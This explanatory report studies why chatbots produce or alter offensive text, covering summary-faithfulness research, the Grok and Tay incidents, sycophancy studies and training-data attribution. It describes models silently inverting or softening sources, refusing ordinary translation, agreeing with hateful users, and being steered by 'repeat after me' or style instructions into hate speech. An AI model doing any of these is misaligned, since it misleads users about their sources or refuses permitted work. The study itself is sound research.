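Safety training can also make a model fail at a task that requires offensive text. *Safety Tax* (2025) gives an example from a reasoning model trained on direct refusals. The model refused to translate the f-word into Spanish because the word is offensive. The example is labeled "Harmless", which is accurate as a safety score but doesn't reflect that the user got no translation.

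Readers can see a refusal, but they may not notice when a model changes a source without telling them. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei and colleagues measured how often models do this. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, in which each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. Both documents in a pair follow the same template, but models accept the claim in one and reject the claim in the other. In one pair, the first document says that infants should sleep on their backs, and the second says that they should sleep on their stomachs. The researchers asked 22 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, from eight families to summarise each document in one sentence.

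Another language model, Qwen-2.5 32B Instruct, judged the summaries. It counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Unfaithful outputs included refusals, summaries that weakened "confirmed" to "claims", and summaries that called the document fiction. In the worst kind, silent inversion, the summary stated the opposite of the source as if the source had said it. For each checkpoint, the researchers then calculated

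FaithGap = faithful summaries of accepted claims (%) − faithful summaries of rejected claims (%)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99.0% of the accepted claims and 66.7% of the rejected ones, so its FaithGap, the difference between the two, was 32.3 percentage points. Counting by pairs gives the same result. Claude was faithful only to the accepted claim in 311 of the 940 pairs and only to the rejected claim in 7, and (311 − 7)/940 is 32.3%.

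Claude's gap was the largest of the 22 under the plain instruction to summarise. The smallest was 3.8 points, for an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3 post-trained without safety data. Every checkpoint summarised at least 94.5% of the accepted claims faithfully, so the gaps don't reflect a general inability to summarise. Larger models usually had larger gaps than smaller ones from the same family.

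A gap can have causes other than safety training. The gap averaged 30.7 points for safety topics, which combined health and science misinformation with social bias, but it also averaged 16.8 points for ordinary facts and mathematics, where a false claim endangers nobody. It was close to zero for contested questions in politics, history and science, on which models have no firm view. Models therefore seem to correct claims they confidently reject, and to do so more often when the subject is sensitive.

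The documents closest to offensive text were about social bias, and claimed, for example, that one ethnic group is lazier than another. Claude faithfully summarised only 25.2% of the rejected claims in these documents, compared with 87.5% of those in health and science misinformation. When it departed from a claim, it usually did so openly. Across all safety topics, it refused to summarise 46.6% of the rejected claims and silently inverted 1.3%.

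The 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model behaved very differently. After training on example answers, it summarised 90.9% of the rejected claims on safety topics faithfully and silently inverted 6.2%. After the next stage, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, it summarised only 36.3% faithfully and silently inverted 46.9%. The share it merely weakened rose much less, from 2.3% to 4.9%. This stage of post-training made the model worse at repeating claims when the task called for it, but a test that counted only offensive or false statements would have recorded the change as an improvement.

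Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs marked faithful summaries of such claims as the worse answers. Their check of Tulu-3's reward model only partly supports this. The reward model preferred the faithful answer in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics, compared with 97.4% on contested questions, so the incentive to be faithful was weaker on safety topics but not reversed.

The researchers tested the effect of safety data directly by post-training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without it. After preference training, the model trained without safety data summarized safety topics faithfully 7.5 percentage points more often. The overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, partly because faithfulness on facts and mathematics became slightly worse. Safety data therefore caused some of the unfaithfulness on sensitive topics, but most of the overall gap remained without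 it. Removing it also lowered the model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4. In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of rejected claims were the better answers, which cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

Telling a model to be faithful had mixed results. An instruction to report only what the document states, without adding any judgement, raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to rejected claims from 78.6% to 96.1%. But the same instruction lowered Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness on social bias from 86.9% to 60.6%, because that model had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which the instruction forbade. Asking a model to reason before it summarised could also lower faithfulness. Claude's faithfulness to rejected claims fell to 10.3%, often because it treated the document as parody or a thought experiment.

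The language model used as a judge probably introduced little error. It agreed with the majority of five human raters on whether each of 100 sampled outputs was faithful. But the researchers generated only one summary per document in each condition, with the software set to pick the most probable tokens. The results therefore don't show how often a chatbot that picks its words partly at random would alter the same document.

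The formal style of the documents matters more. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, 37.2% to 45.7% of the plain summaries were unfaithful, but most of these only weakened the claim. Of 4,592 responses, including those in which the model reasoned first, only 2 showed silent inversion. The 46.9% for Tulu-3 is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

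The documents also contained false or biased claims far more often than slurs, and the researchers did not test translation. When they asked models to extract a document's conclusion exactly as written, which is close to quotation, Claude's gap rose to 45.4 points. The study doesn't measure how often models alter slurs in quotations, though it would be reasonable to expect some models to do so.

### When a language task becomes a loophole

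The opposite error is to process harmful text too readily because the request looks like routine language work. In 2023 Fu and colleagues reported that models' safety training worked less well in some language tasks than in others, and was particularly weak in summarisation. A user could exploit this by asking for a summary of a harmful document instead of asking about its subject directly.

Zahraei and colleagues' findings indicate that several newer models often refuse or alter sensitive documents even when asked only to summarise them. The earlier weakness may remain, because the researchers tested claims rather than instructions for causing harm. They say they are not arguing for models to pass on harmful instructions. If a user pastes in a recipe for a poison and asks for a translation, an exact translation is faithful to the source but gives the recipe to people who could not read the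 original.

An investigator has to consider what the output lets the user do, as well as whether it matches the source. Repeating an abusive message to the user who pasted it gives them nothing new, but translating it into the victim's language may let them send it, which matters if the conversation shows that they plan to. Later requests can also change the task. If a moderator receives a translation of one abusive post and then asks for five more posts in the same style, they are no longer asking for a translation, and the source text does not explain any slurs in the new posts.

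## Testing what the prompt and the user's text contributed

If the task did not require the slur, an investigator can keep the model the same, change the input, and see whether the slur goes away. This test is easy to run because it doesn't require access to the training data or the model's internals, only the ability to run the model again on different text.

### Changing one part of the input at a time

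Besides the user's last message, a chatbot's input usually contains much other text, which can include the system prompt, earlier posts in the thread, pages retrieved by a search, and a stored profile of the user. In an ablation, researchers remove one of these parts and measure what changes. Replacing a part is often better than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the input and may remove what a question refers to. To test the effect of a hostile thread, for example, the investigator could substitute a polite thread of similar length about the same town.

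Each version of the input needs many runs, since most chatbots pick their words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot produces a slur in 23% of its replies to a certain input. A single rerun would probably be clean with or without the suspect instruction. A tester would need to run the original input 12 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the slur at least once.

The reconstructed input also has to match the original, including any posts that users have since deleted and the system prompt used at the time. Outsiders rarely have all of this. Many developers sell direct access to their models through an API, an interface for other programs, which lets an outsider write the system prompt. The company's own app adds instructions that the outsider usually can't remove. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to flatter users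 can differ between the API and the app, so a test through the API may not reproduce what happened in the app.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot answers posts on a social network, and its system prompt tells it to match the tone of the post. Someone tags it under a thread that insults the residents of a town, and its reply insults them too. The investigator tests the offensive thread and a neutral one, each with and without the instruction, and runs each of the four inputs 200 times. With the instruction, 46 replies to the offensive thread and 4 replies to the neutral thread are harmful. Without it, the numbers are 3 and 1.

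Nearly all the harm requires both the instruction and the offensive thread. With neither present, there is one harmful reply. The instruction alone adds three, and the thread alone adds two. If these effects added up, the two together would produce 6 harmful replies, but they produce 46. If each cause multiplied the odds, they would produce about 12, though that estimate is shaky because it depends on the single harmful reply in the baseline.

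The 46 replies therefore can't be divided into those caused by the instruction and those caused by the thread. Removing the instruction prevents 43 of them (93%), and replacing the thread prevents 42 (91%). The company could truthfully say that few of the replies would have happened without the hostile posts, and its users could say the same about the instruction.

The working labels predict different patterns in this test. All counts in the table are invented, and the first row is the example above.

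| Explanation | Instruction, offensive thread | Instruction, neutral thread | No instruction, offensive thread | No instruction, neutral thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard overridden by the instruction and thread together | 46 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguard overridden by the instruction alone | 46 | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| Coverage gap for hostile threads | 46 | 3 | 44 | 1 |
| Trained-in behaviour | 46 | 43 | 44 | 41 |
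| Called-for repetition: the user wants a quotation from the thread | 192 | 0 | 190 | 0 |

Called-for repetition and a coverage gap produce the same pattern, in which harmful replies depend on the thread but not on the instruction. The investigator can separate them by asking the model to comment on the thread instead of quoting from it. Trained-in behaviour can also look like an overridden safeguard. If post-training taught the model to obey instructions about tone even when the result is harmful, the counts would resemble the first or second row. The 3 harmful replies without the instruction show only that the model rarely joins in by default. To tell whether safety training is the reason, the investigator needs to know how the model behaved before that training.

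With 200 runs per input, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 18% to 29% with both causes, 1% to 5% with the instruction alone, and 0.1% to 3% with neither. The last two intervals overlap, so this example is not enough to establish that the instruction has an effect by itself. Each input also used a single thread for all 200 runs. Ten runs on each of 20 similar threads would give the same total and a better idea of how the chatbot behaves in general.

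### Grok in July 2025

xAI says it ran ablations of this kind after Grok, which answers users' posts on the social network X, began to praise Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes what happened on 8 July. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok then posted that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism, and used the phrase "every damn time", which comes from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler".

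xAI took Grok offline that evening. The next day Musk wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", which put the cause in what users had typed and in Grok's readiness to go along with it.

Late on 11 July, xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to the company, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added a set of old instructions to the system, where they stayed live for 16 hours. After "multiple ablations and experiments", xAI identified three lines as the cause:

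- a line telling Grok that it is blunt and has no fear of offending "people who are politically correct";
- a line telling it to work out a post's tone, context and language, and to "reflect that in your response";
- a line telling it to answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating information from the original post.

xAI said these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances in order to be engaging. They also made it reinforce leanings that users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. The line about tone, in particular, made Grok put following those earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. The company removed the old instructions and published the new system prompt.

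Musk's account and xAI's can both be true. If the harm needed both the instructions and the hostile posts, as in the first row of the table, each account described one of the two causes. But Engadget also reports that Grok made some of its Nazi references without any prompting. If those replies followed neutral posts, the instructions alone were sometimes enough to cause the harm.

A prompt instruction alone seems to explain Grok's "white genocide" posts of May 2025. Czopek reports that Grok made them in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Nothing in a question about a baseball player's pay leads to that subject, so the users' text is very unlikely to have contributed.

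### What xAI did not publish

xAI's explanation for July is plausible, because an instruction to reflect the tone of a post is just the kind of line that would make a model echo a hostile one. But its statement gives no number of runs, no description of the threads it tested, and no rate of harmful replies with and without each line. It quotes the three lines it blames, not the whole set of old instructions. Three lines can be present or absent in eight combinations. Testing every combination on one offensive and one neutral thread, 200 times each, would take 3,200 runs, which is not many for a company that operates a public chatbot. The results would show whether one line was enough or whether the three worked only together.

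Such results could also show whether another instruction played a part. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had changed Grok's public prompt to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and Czopek notes that the antisemitic posts followed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt kept a similar line, on condition that empirical evidence supports the claims. This suggests that xAI did not consider the public line dangerous by itself, but the line may have made the old instructions more harmful. Grok's later behaviour can't show whether it did, because Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, within days of the change in instructions.

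Even a complete set of ablations would not show that Grok's safety training was adequate. The three lines are instructions to reply bluntly and engagingly in the tone of the conversation, which many companies might want from a chatbot. None of them mentions Jews, Hitler or any ethnic group. A model with good safety training should be able to follow them without recommending Hitler. If xAI is right that the lines made Grok ignore its core values, ordinary style instructions were enough to override its safeguards. That would be a weakness in the training, whoever was responsible for the update.

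Giving the same lines and threads to models from other developers could test for that weakness. If those models matched the tone but refused to praise Hitler, the difference would probably come from how the developers had trained them. Grok's own training is harder to examine because, according to The Decoder, xAI had published the system prompts but disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods.

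### Hateful text from the web and from users

Grok 4 soon produced "MechaHitler" again, this time from a web search. When users asked for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about its earlier posts. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes xAI's explanation on his blog and records the fix, which was to add instructions that Grok could not trust outside sources about its own identity and should avoid searching for them. An investigator could confirm that the name came from the search by asking the same question with search turned off. If Grok still gave the name, it would have to come from another source, such as the training data.

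xAI had to add more than one rule of this kind. A Grok 4 system prompt that *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces also tells the model to reject any vulgar earlier output of its own that turns up in search results. If Grok's training had taught it to be wary of jokes about itself on the web, it would have had less need for such rules, so the episode looks more like a coverage gap than an overridden safeguard.

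Grok's more routine failures seem to depend mainly on what users write. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 public threads from March to early October 2025. A classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, mostly for obscenity or mild toxicity. Three people read all the flagged replies and found that most fell into two groups. In the first, users had asked Grok to play a character. One wanted a message about floods in Nepal translated in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words added. In the second, Grok had copied the tone of an abusive user. One user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at Grok, and got a correct explanation full of profanity.

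In the Snoop Dogg translation, the prompt arguably called for the model to repeat profanity, or at least to use it. The boiling-water reply is a better candidate for an overridden safeguard, but the researchers only observed these conversations and did not rerun them with a polite user to see whether the profanity disappeared.

Their rate is also probably too low. The classifier found no identity attacks, although the collection period included 8 July. Migliarini and colleagues warn that moderators may have removed the worst posts before the team collected them. The team also appears to have sampled fewer conversations in July. A classifier that detects abusive wording could also miss an antisemitic remark about surnames.

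Racist posts by Grok were in the news again in March 2026. Business Today reported that X was investigating offensive posts about religion and groups of football fans that Grok had written in response to users' prompts. The posts reportedly included jokes about tragedies linked to Liverpool and Manchester United, and both clubs demanded their removal. xAI had not commented at the time. The investigators could have rerun the prompts asking for a joke rather than an offensive joke. If the racism disappeared, they would know the request for offensive content was necessary, but would still have to explain why Grok complied.

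### Tay

Microsoft had faced many of the same questions in 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the language of a young American woman. Microsoft intended Tay to learn from the people who talked to it. Tay went online on 23 March, and Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, many of them racist or sexist.

Many of the worst tweets were direct repetition. Users told Tay to "repeat after me" and typed something offensive, which Tay then posted. Outsiders never learnt whether Microsoft had built this in as a feature or Tay had learnt it. Either way, replacing the user's sentence with a harmless one would have produced a harmless tweet. Other replies contained nothing the user had just typed. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that "it was made up". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*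 also distinguishes Tay's "parroting" from the offensive conversation it later generated itself.

An input ablation works less well for the second kind of reply, because Tay may have changed during the day. If Tay denied the Holocaust in the evening, the cause could have been the user's question, what other users had taught Tay that morning, or Microsoft's original data. To tell these apart, Microsoft would have needed to ask the same question of copies of Tay saved at different times.

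Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's ability to comment, although it also apologised. Critics thought this blamed the users too much. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that Tay was imitating deliberately offensive people and that Microsoft had not taught it what was inappropriate. Miller and colleagues argued in 2017 that developers of such systems must plan for hostile users.

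Microsoft had prepared neutral answers for Tay to give on some subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. Tay had nothing similar for the Holocaust, which suggests a gap in Microsoft's preparation. The users' attack explains why Tay encountered so much hateful text, but not why it had so few defences against it.

### Early measurements of agreement with offensive users

A chatbot can also agree with hateful text without repeating it. If a user writes that women are unintelligent and the chatbot answers "I know, right?", the reply contains no offensive word. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) calls this the yea-sayer effect. It contrasts this with the instigator effect, in which the system produces the harmful content itself, and gives Tay as an example.

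To measure the instigator effect, the researchers kept each model fixed and gave it four kinds of input, including friendly chat and offensive remarks, with 180 inputs of each kind. Three automatic tools then checked the replies. For DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, at least one tool flagged 8.9% of the replies to friendly chat and 44.4% of the replies to offensive remarks. For the larger of two versions of Facebook's BlenderBot, the figure rose from 2.8% to 28.3%. The tools seldom agreed, and one flagged a reply that expressed a preference for whiskey over wine. The direction of the effect is still clear, but its size is uncertain.

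Agreement was harder to measure. Dinan and colleagues wrote 510 insulting statements about social groups and used three automatic methods to judge whether a reply affirmed them. The first counted replies with positive sentiment as affirming, which gave 76.1% for DialoGPT. The second counted replies without a negation, which gave only 4.3%. More than half of DialoGPT's replies began with "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree, so the second method wrongly counted them as disagreement because of the word "don't". The third, a safety classifier that took the conversation into account, flagged 72.0%.

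BlenderBot's responses also depended heavily on how the statement was worded. Each insult appeared in three versions, such as "X are Y" and "I think X are Y", and BlenderBot sometimes agreed strongly with one version and mildly disagreed with another. Testing only one phrasing could therefore mislead an investigator.

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) used human judges instead. They added replies from DialoGPT and GPT-3 to 2,000 Reddit threads and had five people label each thread for offensiveness and agreement. Reddit users' replies agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of inoffensive ones. The researchers suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment usually ignore it, so most of those who reply sympathize with it. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

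The user's text plays a different role here than it did when Tay repeated a sentence. The offensive comment supplies the opinion, but the model learnt the habit of agreeing with it from the training data. An ablation that replaced the comment would correctly show that agreement falls, but it would not show that the model had learnt from Reddit how people answer such comments.

Filtering out offensive training text and adding polite conversations did not stop models from agreeing with offensive comments. DialoGPT's developers had filtered out threads containing offensive phrases, and only 3.4% of the model's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 39.6% of GPT-3's, but it still agreed with offensive comments. In a human evaluation on 250 offensive threads, BlenderBot, which had received extra training on polite conversations, gave the fewest offensive replies of four models, at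 13.6%, but agreed most often, at 26.0%. Its replies were usually warm and empathetic, which is a good quality in most conversations but not when the user says something hateful.

Baheti and colleagues also gave DialoGPT extra training on inoffensive replies. By their automatic measure, its offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but its agreement with offensive comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. When the training examples were also neutral towards the previous comment, agreement fell to 9.0%. The automatic measure tended to miss agreement, and human judges found a smaller drop in agreement, from 21.2% to 17.2%. Still, the results fit a coverage gap, in which teaching a model to avoid offensive words does not teach it to avoid endorsing someone else's.

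### Agreement in newer models

Current chatbots go through far more post-training than DialoGPT did, so the rates from 2021 don't apply to them. Newer studies have mostly measured agreement with opinions and personal decisions rather than with hate speech. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias over several turns of conversation, is closer to the earlier work. It counts a reply as biased for merely agreeing with a biased view, but not for describing the view as harmful or wrong.

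The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested how well six models detect and counter antisemitic and extremist content in more than 25,000 chats. It announced the resulting index in January (ADL, 2026). According to Tom's Guide, Claude came first with a score of 80, and Grok came last, with particular trouble keeping track of context over several turns. JNS, a Jewish news service, reports that the chats took place between August and October 2025. By then xAI had removed the three lines, so Grok's poor result is some evidence that its problems went beyond them. The evidence isn't strong, because failing to counter an extremist claim is different from praising Hitler, and developers have since replaced the models.

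*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) tested models that wrote replies in the role of real social media users. About 5% of the users' own comments were toxic. When the prompt included samples of a user's tweets, the models also produced toxic replies, even where this was not typical of them, and the larger models were often more toxic than the samples. Imitating a hostile user may require some hostility, but it doesn't require more than the user showed.

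Most of the other recent evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often 17 models reversed their first answer just to match a preference the user had stated. The rates ranged from 5% to 56% on everyday advice questions and were lower for more capable models.

Outright agreement may be less common than a failure to object. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' own judgments of an action or opinion with their replies to the user responsible for it. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model had judged an action to be wrong, its reply often left that out. In replies to opinions, full agreement was the least common position, but the models shifted from disagreement towards partial agreement.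 A chatbot that responds to a racist remark with sympathy and no objection would fit this pattern. An investigator should count such replies separately from those that endorse the remark.

Stored information about the user, like the conversation itself, can affect how much a model agrees with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The effect varies between models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles were associated with a 45% increase in agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but no significant change for GPT-5.1.

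Who the user is and what the user says can also affect a model's answers separately. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted most in response to a user's identity but resisted stated opinions, while Llama-3.3-70B did the reverse. Suppose a chatbot with a memory feature endorses a user's slur against a neighbouring town. The investigator should rerun the conversation once without the slur and once without the stored profile, because removing only the slur could miss the profile's effect.

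## Tracing the output to its training data

If a model still produces a slur when the prompt is changed, it probably learnt the slur in training. An investigator can search the training data for the words of the output, or estimate which documents made the output more likely. Both methods require the developer's training data or a good substitute, so they are harder to run than tests that change the prompt.

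### Finding exact matches

The training data of the OLMo models is public, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares a model's response with everything the model trained on. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model, this data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, including the post-training data. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

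Scanning the whole corpus for every phrase would take far too long, so the system builds an index in advance. This index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find the longest match beginning at a given token of the response, the software looks up where the response text from that token onward would fall in the list. Alphabetical order puts passages with the same opening together, so the longest match must start at one of the two neighbouring entries, and the software needs only one lookup per token.

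The whole procedure has five steps:

1. The system finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch, or span, can't run past the end of a sentence or line, and it can't begin or end inside a word.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the smallest products, which tend to be long and contain unusual words. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the response, or 23 for a response of 458 tokens.
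3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The query is the user's prompt together with the response.

If a chatbot's answer about a town contained a ten-word sentence that also appears in an old forum post, the system would probably highlight the sentence and show the post. But the second step discards many spans, so an investigator interested in one sentence should search the index for it directly and note which stage of training any match came from. In one of the researchers' examples, a line of arithmetic in a maths answer matched a post-training document. A slur that matched only post-training data would be a reason to suspect trained-in behaviour.

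Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the documents caused the output. The model may have learnt the sentence from other copies, or assembled it from common phrases. The top document could even be an article condemning the forum post, because BM25 measures shared vocabulary rather than attitude. A failed search is also inconclusive, because one changed word splits a long match into two shorter ones, and an insult translated from another language may not match at all.

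### How long a match needs to be

A short match can be a coincidence. Suppose a corpus has *N* tokens, and each token of a span has probability *p* of occurring at any given position, independently of the tokens around it. The expected number of accidental matches for a span of *n* tokens is

expected matches = *N* · *p*ⁿ

In a corpus of 4 trillion tokens, with *p* equal to 1 in 100, a 6-token span should occur about 4 times by accident, since 4 × 10¹² × 10⁻¹² = 4. A 12-token span should almost never do so, since the expected number is 4 × 10⁻¹², or one match in 250 billion such corpora.

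Rare words make a match more informative. If one of the six tokens has a probability of one in a million, the expected number of accidental matches falls from 4 to 0.0004. A match on a six-token phrase containing an obscure local insult is therefore much better evidence than a match on six common words.

The independence assumption is crude, because words depend heavily on their neighbours. After "once upon a", the next word is almost certainly "time". The formula therefore greatly underestimates how often stock phrases recur. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written stories, poems and speeches with the Pile, a large open corpus. In stories by the base model Llama 3.1 8B, 99.0% of five-token sequences also occurred in the Pile, as did 17.3% of 11-token sequences. The formula would predict almost no matches at 11 tokens.

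Some of those longer matches will be stock phrases and others memorised text, so the 17.3% includes more than coincidences. The match rate also varies with the kind of writing. For Tulu 3 8B, a post-trained version of the same model, 16.8% of the 11-token sequences in speeches matched but only 1.8% of those in poems. An investigator could get a baseline by searching the corpus for sentences of similar length and style that people wrote after it was complete. If many of these match too, a match for the chatbot's sentence is weak evidence of copying.

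### How much toxic text early corpora held

An investigator also needs to know how common similar text is in the corpus. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) was an early attempt to measure this in the data behind GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and in OpenWebText, an open corpus built in a similar way. The researchers scored documents for toxicity and traced the toxic ones to the websites and Reddit communities they came from. Toxic documents were more likely to come from communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined.

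Estimates of how much toxic text a corpus contains depend heavily on the detector. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a list of toxic words flagged 0.01% of documents in C4, a filtered web corpus, while a classifier flagged 5.75%. The word list found little because C4's creators had already removed pages containing words on a similar list. The classifier's figure is high partly because one toxic sentence was enough to flag a whole document. Mendu and colleagues estimate 2.1% for the same corpus. For a particular slur, a direct count of the word and the contexts in which it appears is more useful than any of these totals.

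### Estimating which documents mattered

Exact matching misses documents that affected the output without sharing its wording. Researchers use data attribution to look for them. The best-known method, the influence function, estimates how the model's error on an output would change if the model gave slightly more weight to one document in training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the score as

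influence(*d*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*d*)

Here *d* is the training document, *q* is the output, and *L* is the error, based on −log *p* as in pretraining. The gradient ∇*L* lists how much the error would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. If the gradients for the document and the output point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the output more likely, and the score is positive. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Its inverse gives more weight to parameter changes that least increase the error on the rest of the training data.

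Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, write the formula with a minus sign, so an investigator has to check what a positive score means before comparing results. Computing the full Hessian is impossible for a large model, since with 8 billion parameters it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Practical methods approximate it or leave it out and compare gradients directly. Even then, Liu and colleagues consider influence functions to require too much computation for trillions of tokens, so an investigator would first need to narrow the corpus to a set of candidates.

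The formula may also make a page seem less influential the better the model has memorised it, which is a weakness when tracing memorised jokes. Yu and colleagues show that the gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. If a model already predicts the next word of a punchline with probability 0.99, the gradient is multiplied by 0.01.

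### Checking the scores by retraining

The direct way to check an influence score is to remove the document, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Doing this for every document takes too much computation, so researchers usually remove many at once. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses results from 100 retraining runs of GPT-2, each on a random half of the training text. For each run, the researchers add up the influence scores of the retained text and use the total to predict the model's error on a test passage. They calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual errors across the 100 runs.

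A high correlation shows that the scores work for large random groups of documents, but not that the top-ranked document was the source of a particular sentence. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025) reports that even approximate checks of this kind require hundreds of retraining runs, so researchers have done them only on smaller models.

A joke that appears on hundreds of pages is particularly hard to trace, because removing any one page may change nothing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes training 270 models of 67 million parameters each, with different groups of data removed, to check influence scores. The paper cautions that this check doesn't show that the scores predict the size of a removal's effect. The scores may also miss a group of sentences that has a measurable effect only when the whole group is removed.

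Yu and colleagues measured the problem by teaching a 4-billion-parameter model about made-up functions, such as one that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents each answer came from. They then checked how many of a fact's *N* source documents appeared among the top *N* in each method's ranking. When every fact had one source document, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the sources.

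Much of the loss came from averaging over whole documents, in which only a few tokens contained the evidence. The researchers changed the gradient so that it no longer shrank for confident predictions, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, this raised the share of sources found by a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100%. On a separate set of real facts, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining reduced the model's accuracy by 40% with the changed gradient, compared with 8% before. But the answers in the tests on invented facts were single tokens, much shorter than a joke or a threat.

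### When attribution finds the wrong documents

An influential document may not contain what the investigator is looking for. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of scoring influence by retraining small models on controlled selections of data. High-scoring documents were relevant on average, but did not always contain the grammatical feature or fact in question. If a model outputs a slur, a high-scoring page might therefore be about a town mentioned in the same output and contain no slur.

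The error can be worse when the training data includes safety examples. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, trained models on the mixture, and tested how well attribution methods ranked the unsafe ones, with 1 as a perfect score. On a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a method called LESS scored 0.704, but only 0.515 when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests. The score for WildGuard, a classifier applied to the text itself, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

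The attribution methods failed to distinguish refusals from the unsafe answers that resembled them. An investigator who looked only at the top-ranked documents could conclude that safety examples had caused a slur, and a developer who then deleted those examples might make the model worse. Someone needs to read the documents, or at least run a classifier on them, before acting on the ranking.

The studies also disagree about whether influence scores are better than an ordinary word search. BM25, a word-search method, did well in Yu and colleagues' tests because the invented functions had unique names. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the source documents so that the wording matched less closely. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BM25 then put 31.3% of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 62.6% for a method that compares gradients. A word search is therefore a sensible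 choice for an output with an unusual slur, but attribution is more useful if the model expressed the same prejudice in new words. No method was best on every task in *DATE-LM*.

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven models and five sets of training data. They grouped the methods by the information they use: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model), or shared words. They then tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same group. For methods from different groups, it exceeded 65% only between word-overlap and embedding methods.

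Because of this disagreement, the usual shortcut of searching for shared words first and calculating influence scores only for the results may miss documents that the influence method would have ranked highly. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could also choose the method that supports the claim they prefer. For example, a developer who would rather blame the web than its own post-training data could try several methods and publish only one. Choosing the method before looking at the results, and reporting every method tried, would make this harder.

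### Building in markers during training

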